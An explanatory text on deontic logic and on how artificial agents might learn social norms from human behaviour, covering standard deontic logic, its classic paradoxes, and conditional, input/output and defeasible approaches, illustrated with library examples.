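# Norms in Deontic Logic and How Agents Learn Them from Human Behaviour

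## What a norm is, and why an agent may have to infer it

Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition. It gives an artificial agent, such as a robot or a software assistant, a precise way to store rules of conduct and draw conclusions from them, but it does not supply the rules. Some rules come from statutes and posted notices, but most of the rules people follow in ordinary settings are unwritten. To respect those, an agent has to infer them from what people do, say and object to.

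Someone visiting a library for the first time wants to know whether talking is allowed there. Most people are reading, two are whispering, and several at the checkout counter are talking in normal voices. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle use a similar scene in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* to point out that two observers could reach opposite conclusions. Without making an obvious mistake, one could decide that the library forbids talking, and the other, having noticed the group at the counter, could decide that it permits talking.

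### Norms and their neighbours

A norm is a rule that makes a behaviour obligatory, permitted or forbidden for certain agents in a certain context. The behaviour can be an action, like talking, or a state, like being quiet. The context is the set of conditions under which the norm applies. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) say that it includes the place, the time, the kind of event, the roles of the people present and the agent's own role. A librarian at the information desk may therefore have to talk while a reader nearby must not.

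An obligation requires a behaviour, a prohibition forbids it, and a permission allows it. Logicians write these as Op, Fp and Pp, but defining the three operators exactly is harder than it looks. An agent violates an obligation by not doing what it requires and a prohibition by doing what it forbids, but leaving a permission unused is not a violation. A sanction is an observable response to behaviour that someone considers a violation, such as a fine, a rebuke or a frown.

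Several norms usually apply at once. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, describe someone whose phone rings in a library. The person whispers "hold on", leaves, and takes the call outside in a normal voice. They attribute this behaviour to a norm that one should answer when someone calls, a norm against talking on the phone in a library, and a permission to whisper there briefly. The newcomer's question was therefore too broad, because "talking" covers whispering, chatting and phone calls, and different norms may apply to each in the library.

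Researchers disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of a norm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, a simulated community built to test how well agents pick up unfamiliar norms, define a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. Malle and colleagues (2019) define it as an instruction to do or not do something in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. They leave sanctions out because a community might never have needed to punish anyone to keep a norm going. Their definition is safer for a learner (the agent that infers norms). If every visitor to a library keeps quiet, nobody gets shushed, and a learner that looked only for sanctions would wrongly conclude that the library has no rule about noise.

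The two conditions in that definition correspond to an old distinction in social psychology. A descriptive norm is a regularity in what people in a group do. An injunctive norm is what people in the group hold that one must, may or must not do. In an example from Malle and colleagues, plenty of people put milk in their coffee but do not demand it of one another. They do expect each other to queue for the coffee. A strong demand also sometimes outlasts the practice while a community is changing its ways. The newcomer in the library wants to learn the injunctive norms but mostly sees descriptive ones.

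Goals and preferences make norms harder to infer, because they also produce regular behaviour. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a response to a norm. Someone reading silently may be following a rule or may simply be reading. People have little trouble telling norms from preferences, though their conduct does not reliably show the difference. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) asked participants what they would want to do in various pictured scenes. The answers overlapped with what others said one is supposed to do there, but were clearly distinguishable from it.

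### Why a designer cannot simply write the list

An alternative to inference is to ask people what the norms are and program in the answers. In 2017, the group around the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz reported two experiments that give some idea of what a list of those answers would look like.

In the first, 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each looked at photographs of four everyday scenes from a set of eight that included a library, a boardroom, a jogging path and a cave. For each picture they had 60 seconds to type as many actions as came to mind. Some typed what one is allowed to do there, some what one is not allowed to do, and some what one is supposed to do. The researchers took the seven most frequent answers for each scene and each type of norm. Of these, Sarathy and colleagues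 report, 95% of the prescribed actions (the obligations, in the terms used above) came up for only one scene, against 84% of the permitted ones. The companion paper of 2017 gives a slightly different tally for permissions, with only 5 of 56 appearing in more than one scene, perhaps because the two papers count recurring actions differently. The overlap between scenes was small by either count.

In the second experiment, another 360 people saw the same pictures and judged 14 actions for each, answering yes or no to a question such as "Are you allowed to do this here?" Seven of the actions were local, meaning that they were the top seven for that scene. The other seven were imported from the top sevens of other scenes. For the library, these included running (from the jogging path), eating (from the beach) and talking (from the restaurant). Participants accepted the library's local actions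 as permitted 99% of the time and the imported ones 43% of the time. Across all eight scenes, the rates were 97.2% and 66.1%.

About a third of the time, people judged an action impermissible in one place when others had named it as permissible somewhere else. A designer therefore needs a separate list of permitted actions for each context. But people in the second experiment also accepted two thirds of the actions taken from other scenes, so an action's absence from the first experiment's answers for a scene is poor evidence that it is forbidden there. For example, only 32% of participants named "being quiet" as something one may do in a library, though the others can hardly have believed it was banned.

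Prohibitions may be harder to list than other norms. In their fuller report of 2021, Malle and colleagues used the same eight scenes and looked at the ten most frequent answers. Only 48.8% of the prohibitions were unique to one scene, compared with 87.5% of the prescriptions and 82.5% of the permissions. People also came up with fewer prohibitions, about 5 per scene against 6.4 prescriptions, and agreed less about them. The researchers favour the explanation that a scene brings to mind what one should do in it, while people think of a prohibition only when they consider the forbidden action. If that is right, people asked to list norms will leave out the prohibitions that no human visitor would think of breaking, such as the one against murder on a beach, and a machine without that background may need those. The uniqueness figures deserve some caution, since a cave and a boardroom have little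 in common to begin with, and eight kinds of restaurant would presumably share far more norms.

A complete list would also go out of date, though sources disagree about how quickly. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, describe norms as vast in number, quick to change and often arbitrary. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) likewise includes arbitrary content and rapid change among the regularities that any theory of norms has to explain. An agent cannot derive an arbitrary norm, such as a dress code or a greeting ritual, from general principles about harm. The largest survey evidence, however, suggests that norms change slowly. Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, had 25,422 people in 90 societies rate the appropriateness of 15 behaviours in 10 situations.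 Where they could compare the ratings with a study from twenty years earlier, the changes were small but consistent. Crying and wearing headphones had become more acceptable nearly everywhere, and arguing and flirting less acceptable. Norms also varied far more across situations than across societies.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The survey asked about broad behaviours such as talking and eating, and a designer could probably write down reasonable defaults for those. The fast and arbitrary variation is in local conventions. In Li and colleagues' example, a new staff member at a care home has to discover where to walk without disturbing the residents, when anyone may change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. No survey covers such conventions, and colleagues may not mention them either. Signs are rare, as Malle and colleagues observed in 2019,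 and spoken instruction in norms may be rarer still. People often show disapproval through silence, avoidance or exclusion, which, as Wynn and colleagues stress, leaves the offender without knowing which rule was at issue. The 2019 paper proposed a hybrid, in which the designer supplies a starting set of norms and the agent corrects and extends it by learning. That still seems sensible given the evidence, because a designer's list is useful but will be incomplete.

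### The inference problem

The learner has to infer a hidden set of norms from a record of behaviour and state how sure it is of each norm. Each norm combines a type (obligatory, permitted or forbidden), a context and a behaviour, for example "forbidden, in the reading room, talking". The record contains what the observed agents did, where they did it and how others responded. Even a single scene with 14 actions, each either permitted or not, has 2^14, or 16,384, possible combinations. Sarathy and colleagues express the learner's confidence as an interval for each norm, and other researchers use a single probability.

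Malle and colleagues argued in 2019 that an agent that only copies how people behave cannot express what it has learned. It also cannot recognise that two norms conflict, since it has no representation of either. And it may have copied a habit rather than a norm.

Being unsure about a norm is different from being unsure about the situation. The newcomer may not know whether the reading room forbids talking, and watching more people there will help settle that uncertainty about the norm. The newcomer may also be unsure about the facts, such as whether the man who spoke was a member of staff, or whether the librarian frowned at him or at her screen. The context can be uncertain too, because the checkout counter may or may not count as "in the library" for the purposes of the rule. Suppose 80 people sit silently in the reading room and 20 people talk at the counter. A learner that groups all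 100 under "library" finds 80% silence and may infer a weak norm of quiet with many exceptions. More observation of the same kind will only make it surer of the 80%. If it instead separated the two places, it would find that everyone is silent in the reading room and everyone talks at the counter. The two observers at the start disagreed about the boundaries of the context in this way, and they could argue about the norm for a long time without noticing.

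Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives one way to go from the record to a degree of confidence. Let H be a norm hypothesis, a candidate norm such as "talking is forbidden in the reading room", and let E be an observation. In its odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

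The left side is the odds that the norm exists after the observation, and the first factor on the right is the odds before it. The second factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the norm exists than if it does not. Suppose the newcomer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the norm exists, and assumes that a visitor stays silent with probability 0.9 if talking is forbidden and 0.6 if it is not. Each silent visitor then multiplies the odds by 1.5, so ten of them raise the odds to about 14 to 1. A visitor who then talks has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, which lowers the odds to about 3.6 to 1. Multiplying the ratios assumes that visitors act independently, given whether the norm exists, so it would give too much weight to four friends chatting together, who are closer to one observation than to four.

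The remaining tools describe how agents act. A state describes the situation at a given moment, such as who is where in the library and whether the newcomer has found a book. In each state an agent chooses an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward is a number that measures how good a step was for the agent. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability. Li and colleagues add norms to this scheme, and the newcomer can see the state but not the norm. A function w equals 1 when an agent's step is permissible under the norm and 0 when it is not, the sanction is ω = 1 − w, and the newcomer's reward is the reward for its task minus λω, where λ is a positive penalty. In the library, finding the book adds to the newcomer's reward and being shushed subtracts λ. Talking is always physically possible,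 so the newcomer cannot learn what the library permits by testing what it can do. In their simulation every violation draws an immediate sanction that everyone can see, so an act that draws none is permitted. A visitor to a real library cannot safely infer this, because the librarian may not have heard a violation or may have chosen not to respond.

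## Standard deontic logic and the paradoxes that limit it

An agent that has settled on some norms still has to work out what they require together, whether two of them conflict, and whether someone has broken one. Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the system that logicians have studied most for this kind of reasoning. It takes only a few lines to state, but it gives wrong results in a handful of simple cases, some of which an agent working at the library would soon meet.

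### From acts to sentences

In the survey *Deontic Logic*, Hilpinen and McNamara (2012) trace the central idea to medieval philosophy. Philosophers of the 14th century treated obligation as a kind of necessity and permission as a kind of possibility, and so arrived at the same links between the two notions that logicians use now. The modern subject began with the paper *Deontic Logic* (1951, reprinted in 1957) by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Von Wright took permission as the one undefined notion and used it to define the others, so that an act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its omission is forbidden.

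Von Wright's main principle is that doing A or B is permitted exactly when at least one of A and B is permitted. In his example, speaking loudly or smoking is permitted in a reading room if and only if at least one of them is. But doing A and B may be forbidden even when each is permitted. I may be free to promise you a gift and free not to give it to you, but not free to do both. Von Wright added that, for any act, either the act or its omission is permitted, reasoning that nobody would call the same act both obligatory and forbidden.

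Von Wright's letters stood for kinds of act, such as theft, so his language could not express that something ought to be obligatory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supplement *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*). Later logicians developed SDL by letting the letters stand for whole sentences and starting from obligation rather than permission.

### The axioms and the ideal worlds

In SDL, p and q stand for sentences such as "the visitor is quiet". The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The arrow in p → q means "if p then q" in a thin sense: the whole is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. The operator O turns a sentence into a new one, and two definitions give the other operators:

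- Pp = ¬O¬p (p is permitted if its negation is not obligatory)
- Fp = O¬p (p is forbidden if its negation is obligatory)

SDL keeps all of ordinary propositional logic, including modus ponens, the rule that p and p → q together yield q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006, revised 2021) gives two further axioms and one rule:

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, then its "then" part is too.
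- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem.

Necessitation looks odd, since it makes it obligatory that the visitor is either quiet or not quiet. Von Wright refused to count such obligations as truths of logic. The rule also leaves SDL unable to describe a time when nothing was obligatory, for instance before there were any rational agents. Few logicians defend it on its merits. They keep it because it places SDL in a large and well-understood family, the normal modal logics. An empty obligation would not mislead a machine, but necessitation and K together have a stronger consequence, and most of the paradoxes depend on it. The proof takes four steps:

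1. Suppose that p → q is a theorem.
2. By necessitation, O(p → q) is a theorem.
3. By K, O(p → q) → (Op → Oq).
4. By modus ponens from steps 2 and 3, Op → Oq is a theorem.

According to the principle logicians call inheritance, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. This usually gives the right result. For example, if a visitor must be quiet and seated, then the visitor must be quiet.

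The semantics interprets these formulas using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which people meet all the norms in force. Op is true if p holds in every ideal world, Pp if p holds in at least one, and Fp if p holds in none. This set must contain at least one world, which makes D true. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to hold in every ideal world, and so, as *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) puts it, there would be no ideal world. Op does not imply p, because people can break the rules and so the actual world need not be ideal.

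Alan Ross Anderson derived practically the same logic by defining obligation in terms of sanctions, which bears on the dispute about whether sanctions belong in the definition of a norm. He defined Op as "necessarily, if p fails, then s", where s originally stood for something like a sanction or a liability to one, and he assumed that s is avoidable. With a suitable notion of necessity, this yields exactly the theorems of SDL. In a simulation where every violation draws an immediate sanction, s could stand for the sanction itself. In a library where the librarian sometimes lets violations go unsanctioned, s has to stand for the liability, because otherwise the definition would imply that offenders who escaped a sanction had no obligation.

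### Obligatory, optional, impermissible

SDL sorts every sentence into exactly one of three classes: obligatory, optional or impermissible (forbidden). Two weaker statuses each cover two of these classes. A sentence is permissible if it is obligatory or optional, and omissible if it is optional or impermissible.

| Status | Formula | In the ideal worlds | In the reading room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Op | p holds in all | being quiet |
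| Optional | ¬Op ∧ ¬O¬p | p holds in some but not all | reading a newspaper |
| Impermissible | O¬p | p holds in none | shouting |
| Permissible | ¬O¬p | p holds in at least one | being quiet, reading a newspaper |
| Omissible | ¬Op | p fails in at least one | reading a newspaper, shouting |

Propositional logic alone guarantees that each sentence falls into at least one of the three classes, and axiom D guarantees that no sentence is both obligatory and impermissible. D also implies that everything obligatory is permissible. This is often easy to miss in ordinary speech, because people seldom mention a permission when they could mention the obligation. In the photograph experiment, most participants did not list being quiet as something one may do in a library.

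If a visitor reads a newspaper and nobody objects, a learner has some evidence that reading newspapers is permissible, but still can't tell whether it is optional or (improbably) obligatory. The classification also has no category for behaviour that no rule addresses, such as the encyclopedia's example of a website that stored people's search data before any law dealt with the practice. In SDL, whatever is not forbidden is permitted, so a program that assumes there is no prohibition whenever it has found none will treat forbidden actions as permitted until it learns the rules against them.

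### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross observed that "Post the letter!" does not seem to imply "Post the letter or burn it!" The corresponding inference is valid in SDL. "The letter is mailed" (m) logically implies "the letter is mailed or burned" (m ∨ b), so by inheritance Om implies O(m ∨ b), an obligation that burning the letter would fulfil.

The main reply is that the conclusion is true but misleading to say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hector-Neri Castañeda argued in 1981 that nobody who knew that John ought to mail the letter would say only that he ought to mail it or burn it. The participants who left "being quiet" off their lists of permissions similarly left the weaker claim unsaid.

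The reply is stronger than it may look, because no obligation to burn the letter follows in SDL, even if the letter stays unmailed. Deriving Ob from O(m ∨ b) with axiom K would require O¬m, an obligation not to mail the letter, but we have only the fact ¬m. Persson (2009), in *Svar till Danielsson om Alf Ross' paradox*, argues that "you ought to mail it or burn it" and "you do not mail it" support "you ought to burn it" only if the first sentence is read to mean that you ought to do one of the two rather than anything else, and that neither has priority over the other. The original order to mail the letter does not imply this stronger claim.

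People often use "or" to offer a choice, and Aloni and Ciardelli (2011), in *A Semantics for Imperatives*, take this as the natural reading of commands that contain "or". Their paper *A logical account of free choice imperatives* treats a command as a partial specification of a set of options, so that "post it" no longer implies "post it or burn it". Danielsson (2008), in *Alf Ross igen*, notes that little of von Wright's 1951 logic survives if inheritance is given up altogether, and suspects that this is why so many people have worked so hard to make the strange inference sound normal.

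Derived obligations become dangerous when a machine acts on them. A program that turned each one into a task and looked for the easiest way to complete it might well burn the letter. So might a program that graded itself on the share of obligations it had met, since burning the letter would violate one obligation but fulfill as many weakened versions of it as the program had derived. An agent can avoid both errors by assigning tasks and counting violations only for norms in the form it first stored them, and by using derived obligations to check consistency.

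### Free choice permission

SDL has the opposite problem with permissions, which imply too little. If a librarian tells a robot, "You may wait in the lobby or in the café," anyone would conclude that each place is permitted. In SDL, P(l ∨ c) means only that at least one of them is permitted. This follows from von Wright's rule for "or", which the ideal-world semantics preserves. P(l ∨ c) is true if the robot is in the lobby or the café in some ideal world, but the lobby could be the only one of the two that occurs in any ideal world, and then the café is not permitted.

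Adding the missing inference as an axiom, P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq), has a disastrous effect. Let w be "the robot whispers" and s "the robot shouts":

1. Suppose that whispering is permitted: Pw.
2. Whispering logically implies whispering or shouting, and permission passes to logical consequences just as obligation does, so P(w ∨ s).
3. By the new axiom, Ps.

A robot that may whisper may therefore shout, and by the same steps it may do anything else.

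The usual reply again separates what a sentence means from what a speaker conveys by it. Von Wright addressed the issue in a footnote in 1951. He wrote that in ordinary language, permission to do A or B sometimes implies permission to do both and sometimes permission to do just one, and that his own "or" was neutral between them. A designer can follow him by translating the librarian's sentence as Pl ∧ Pc before applying any logic. SDL then gives the right answer, but translating speech into formulas becomes the hard part. Current systems often use a language model for this, and how reliably those models draw such inferences has to be tested by experiment.

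Other logicians change the meaning of "permitted". An action is strongly permitted if every way of carrying it out ends in an acceptable state. Strong permission to wait in the lobby or the café does give permission for each, because every way of waiting in the lobby is also a way of waiting in the lobby or the café. But strong permission to whisper would also cover whispering while tearing pages out of a book. Very few ordinary permissions are that strong, so a robot that accepted only strong permissions could do very little.

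### Forrester's gentle murder

Inheritance causes a worse problem when an obligation presupposes something bad. Hilpinen and McNamara trace the problem to the 12th century, when Stephen Langton considered a man who visits his sick father. Necessarily, if the man visits his sick father, his father is sick. But if he ought to visit, it hardly follows that his father ought to be sick. Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958 has the same form. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, inheritance implies that Smith ought to have been robbed. A care robot that adopted such derived obligations as goals would therefore have a reason to injure the people it is supposed to help.

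James Forrester's version of 1984 produces an outright contradiction. A legal system forbids Smith to murder Jones, and adds that if Smith does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently. Let m be "Smith murders Jones" and g "Smith murders Jones gently":

1. O¬m (Smith ought not to murder Jones).
2. m → Og (if he does, he ought to do it gently).
3. m (he does).
4. Og, by modus ponens from steps 2 and 3.
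5. Og → Om, by inheritance, because murdering gently is murdering.
6. Om, by modus ponens from steps 4 and 5, which contradicts step 1 by axiom D.

Forrester blamed inheritance and thought logicians might have to give it up. Most replies focus instead on the conditional rule. *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* (Robinson, 1986) discusses a version in which the obligation covers the whole conditional, O(m → g), and Forrester needs an extra principle of "adverbial detachment" to reach his contradiction. Without that principle, SDL does not yield Og. This reply is not enough, however, because O(m → g) is nearly uninformative. It already follows from O¬m, and so does the obligation that if Smith murders Jones, he does it brutally.

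Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's reply, probably the best known, is that the rule is ambiguous in scope. On the harmless reading, there is a murder, and the obligation is that *it* be gentle. The gentleness of an event implies nothing about whether Smith ought to murder anyone. This seems right about adverbs, though the details have been debated for decades. Castañeda called this the deepest paradox in deontic logic, and *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023) argues that it is ill-formulated.

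Even a good account of adverbs leaves a practical problem in step 4, where a fact about wrongdoing creates a new obligation. As the encyclopedia notes, that fact might be about the future. Suppose a delivery robot must not cut through the reading room during an exam, but has a rule to go slowly if it does. If it predicts from its own schedule that it will cut through, and treats that prediction as a fact, it acquires an obligation to go slowly through a room it could still avoid.

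### Chisholm's paradox

Roderick Chisholm's paradox of 1963 needs neither adverbs nor a strange use of "or". It concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another obligation has been violated. Let g be "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t "Jones tells them he is coming":

1. Jones ought to go: Og.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(g → t).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O¬t.
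4. He does not go: ¬g.

These sentences describe an ordinary situation. They appear to be consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In SDL they lead to a contradiction:

5. Og → Ot, from sentence 2 by K.
6. Ot, by modus ponens from sentence 1 and step 5.
7. O¬t, by modus ponens from sentences 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬t, from step 6 by D, which contradicts step 7.

An obvious suspicion is that the formulas treat the two conditionals differently, with O outside the arrow in sentence 2 and inside it in sentence 3. There are four ways to place the operators:

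| "If he goes, he tells them" | "If he does not go, he ought not to tell them" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Contradiction |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Consistent, but the rule against telling follows from Og |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Consistent, but the rule for telling follows from ¬g |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Consistent, but both rules are redundant |

Og implies O(¬g → ¬t) by inheritance, because g logically implies ¬g → ¬t (the "if" part is false when g is true). By the same reasoning, Og implies O(¬g → t), which would have Jones announce a visit he is not going to make. O(¬g → ¬t) therefore cannot express the rule. The formula g → Ot is true merely because Jones does not go, and so is g → O¬t. When he stays at home, formulas of this form therefore cannot distinguish a community that expects visitors to announce themselves from one that forbids it.

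A programmer would probably choose the consistent reading that puts O in the consequent of both conditionals, because it resembles an ordinary if-then rule and gives the right instruction, O¬t. But this reading also leads to what logicians call the pragmatic oddity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates this with a promise to help a friend on Friday. You ought to keep the promise, and if you do not, you ought to apologise on Saturday. If you break the promise, SDL combines the two obligations and concludes that you ought both to keep it and to apologise for not keeping it.

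Dropping axiom D does not fix the original formulas either. Ot and O¬t would no longer be formally inconsistent, but they would still describe a dilemma between telling and not telling that Jones does not face. They would also make everything both obligatory and forbidden. Since t logically implies ¬t → q for any q, Ot yields O(¬t → q) by inheritance, and axiom K then yields Oq from this and O¬t.

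A library's lending software might reason in SDL from three rules. Borrowers ought to return books on time. It ought to be that if they do, they pay no fine. If they do not, they ought to pay one. After one late book, the software would conclude that the borrower must pay and must not pay, and from that contradiction it could derive anything, including an obligation to delete the catalogue. A machine that had broken a rule itself would be in the same position, and would lose all guidance, including on how to limit the damage. A learner that discarded every set of norms that became inconsistent with its observations would discard the library's actual rules after the first late book.

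The cause is that, in the semantics, Op depends only on the ideal worlds. Jones goes in all of them, so they contain no information about what he should do if he stays at home. The usual lesson, which *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) describes as obvious, is that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can reach from here, not on a perfect one. Loewer and Belzer's *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* explains how the paradox persuaded logicians that they needed a separate operator for conditional obligation, which led to several rival logics.

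### What the standard system still does well

SDL still does most of what an agent needs for norms that hold unconditionally. If the reading room requires quiet and forbids phone calls, the agent can derive that a visitor must be quiet and off the phone. If a new member of staff then orders visitors to take calls there, the agent can use SDL to detect the conflict. To find a violation, the agent compares Op with the fact that p is false. These inferences are plainly correct, and avoiding Ross's letter would not justify replacing SDL with a logic that loses them.

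SDL is also decidable: a mechanical procedure can always determine in finite time whether a formula is a theorem. Von Wright supplied one for his own system. For two acts, A and B, he listed the four combinations (both, A alone, B alone, neither) and drew up a truth table of which are permitted. His principle that an act or its omission is always permitted rules out the row in which all four are forbidden, leaving 15 rows. The tables grow to 255 rows for three acts and 65,535 for four, but later methods do not require writing them out. Many richer logics are undecidable. Von Wright warned that once the language includes statements like "somebody permits everybody to do A", the decision problem is solvable for many interesting cases but not for all.

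Most norms depend on context, as the library scenes showed, but a designer can work around that by keeping a separate list of unconditional norms for each context and applying SDL to the relevant list. This fails when a norm on a list takes effect only if someone has broken another, such as a library's rule that borrowers must pay a fine for returning books late.

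## Conditional obligations, exceptions and conflicting norms

A borrower owes a fine only if a book is returned late, but standard deontic logic (SDL) has no satisfactory way to express that condition. Combining its obligation operator, O, with the material conditional produces either a contradiction or a redundant formula. Logicians have since either built the condition into the operator or treated norms as rules of inference instead of sentences. Others have allowed exceptions and stronger norms to override a norm. An agent needs such overrides when two of its norms conflict.

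### Ranking the worlds

The dyadic operator takes two sentences, and O(q|p) means "given p, q is obligatory". Its semantics ranks possible worlds from best to worst, whereas SDL only divided them into ideal and non-ideal. O(q|p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. An unconditional obligation Oq becomes O(q|⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so it is true when q holds in all the best worlds overall.

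In dyadic form, Chisholm's norms for Jones are O(g|⊤) (he ought to go to his neighbours), O(t|g) (if he goes, he ought to tell them) and O(¬t|¬g) (if he does not go, he ought not to tell them). Two basic sentences give four possible worlds, and the following ranking makes all three norms true:

| Rank | World | What Jones does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g, t | goes, and tells them |
| 2 | ¬g, ¬t | stays at home and tells them nothing |
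| 3 | g, ¬t | goes unannounced |
| 4 | ¬g, t | says he is coming and stays at home |

Jones goes in the best world, so O(g|⊤) is true. He goes in worlds 1 and 3, and in the better of these he tells them, so O(t|g) is true. He stays at home in worlds 2 and 4, and in the better of these he tells them nothing, so O(¬t|¬g) is true. If he in fact stays at home, that means only that the actual world is 2 or 4. The norms are also independent, as they should be. For example, swapping worlds 2 and 4 makes the third norm false and leaves the other two true. But the norms do not fix the whole ranking. Worlds 2 and 3 could change places, so someone who had learned only these norms could not tell whether an unannounced visit is better or worse than staying at home and telling them nothing.

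The contradiction is gone because O(t|⊤) and O(¬t|¬g) have different conditions. But the logic also no longer allows factual detachment, which derives an actual obligation from a conditional norm and the fact that its condition holds. Jones stays at home and O(¬t|¬g) is true, but O(¬t|⊤) is false because he tells his neighbours in the best worlds. Adding factual detachment would bring the contradiction back. The logic does still allow deontic detachment, which derives O(t|⊤) from O(g|⊤) and O(t|g). If Jones goes in all the best worlds, then those are also the best worlds in which he goes, so he tells his neighbours in all of them. This means that if Jones is not going, but considers only his unconditional obligations when deciding whether to tell his neighbours, he will tell them he is coming.

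A common repair is to detach an obligation only when its condition is settled, meaning that the agent can no longer change it. Once the last bus has left, ¬g is settled and ¬t is obligatory for Jones. While he can still catch the bus, ¬g is not settled, even if he knows he will not take it. The same rule applies to the delivery robot that predicted it would cut through the reading room. It can still choose another route, so its prediction creates no obligation to go slowly. However, the agent needs a way to tell which facts are settled, and the ranking does not provide one.

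The dyadic operator also allows for exceptions. "Given that you are in the reading room, you must not shout" does not imply "given that you are in the reading room and it is on fire, you must not shout", because the best worlds with a reader in the room contain no fire. But the ranking treats exceptions and violations alike, since a fire and a broken promise both lead to a worse world. A system that issues fines must be able to distinguish a reader who shouts "Fire!", and has broken no rule, from Jones, who has broken one.

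### Norms as rules

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, starts from the idea that norms are neither true nor false. "Be quiet in here" is an instruction, while "This library requires quiet" is a statement about that instruction and can be true or false. A learner assigns probabilities to such statements, so it can be 90% sure that a norm exists without treating the norm itself as true or false.

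A norm in this logic is a pair (condition, obligation). The simplest version of the logic has three steps:

1. Take the facts and everything that follows from them.
2. Find every norm whose condition is now on the list.
3. Collect the obligations of those norms and everything that follows from them.

Jones's norms are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t). With no facts, only the first applies, and the output is g. To get t as well, we need a version that feeds obligations back in as if they were facts. With the fact ¬g, the simple version applies the first and third norms and gives g and ¬t. This output is consistent, and factual detachment is built in, but the output also includes g ∧ ¬t, an obligation to go without saying he is coming, which is the pragmatic oddity again. The feedback version does worse because it adds g to a list that already contains ¬g. Everything follows from that contradiction,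 so all three norms apply.

Makinson and van der Torre added constraints in 2001. The agent now looks for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Given ¬g, it drops (⊤, g) and keeps the other two norms, so the output is ¬t, the right instruction for a man who is staying at home. To check for a violation, the agent applies the original norms without any facts, gets g, and compares this with ¬g. It can therefore determine separately what to do now and whether someone has violated a norm, both of which a library needs to know.

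Uncertain facts cause a further difficulty. Suppose visitors and staff must all wear badges, and a robot knows only that a woman is one or the other. The simple version gives no obligation, because neither condition follows from the facts. A stronger version allows reasoning by cases, so it follows that she must wear a badge. Piazza and Sabatini (2025) say in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* that proof methods for the whole family are still immature.

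### Exceptions and priorities

A defeasible norm applies by default but gives way to an exception or a stronger norm. It is activated when its condition holds. An activated norm is defeated when one of its exceptions holds or when it conflicts with a stronger norm that is itself activated and undefeated. An agent violates a norm only by failing to do what it requires while the norm is activated and undefeated.

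Suppose a library has three norms:

- **Quiet:** everyone in the reading room must be silent, unless the fire alarm is sounding.
- **Closing:** ten minutes before closing time, staff must announce it aloud in every room.
- **Evacuation:** when the fire alarm sounds, staff must tell everyone to leave at once.

The library ranks Evacuation above Closing and Closing above Quiet. A librarian standing in the reading room then has these obligations:

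| Situation | Activated | Defeated | The librarian must |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary afternoon | Quiet | none | be silent |
| Ten minutes before closing | Quiet, Closing | Quiet, by Closing | announce the time |
| Alarm in the afternoon | Quiet, Evacuation | Quiet, by its exception | tell everyone to leave |
| Alarm ten minutes before closing | all three | Quiet, by its exception; Closing, by Evacuation | tell everyone to leave |

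The exception and the priority have the same effect for the librarian but different effects for a reader. During the alarm, a reader may talk even though no norm requires it, because the exception suspends Quiet for everyone. At closing time, Closing overrides Quiet only where the two conflict, and Closing applies only to staff. The librarian may therefore make the announcement, but a reader who chats during it violates Quiet. A learner that treated both cases as "people sometimes talk in the reading room" would miss this difference.

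Defeat also affects sanctions. In Piazza and Sabatini's parking rule, a driver who double-parks must pay a fine if they ought not to double-park. Similarly, a library borrower should owe a fine only if the book is late and the obligation to return it was in force. If a fire closed the library on the due date, the obligation was defeated and the borrower owes no fine.

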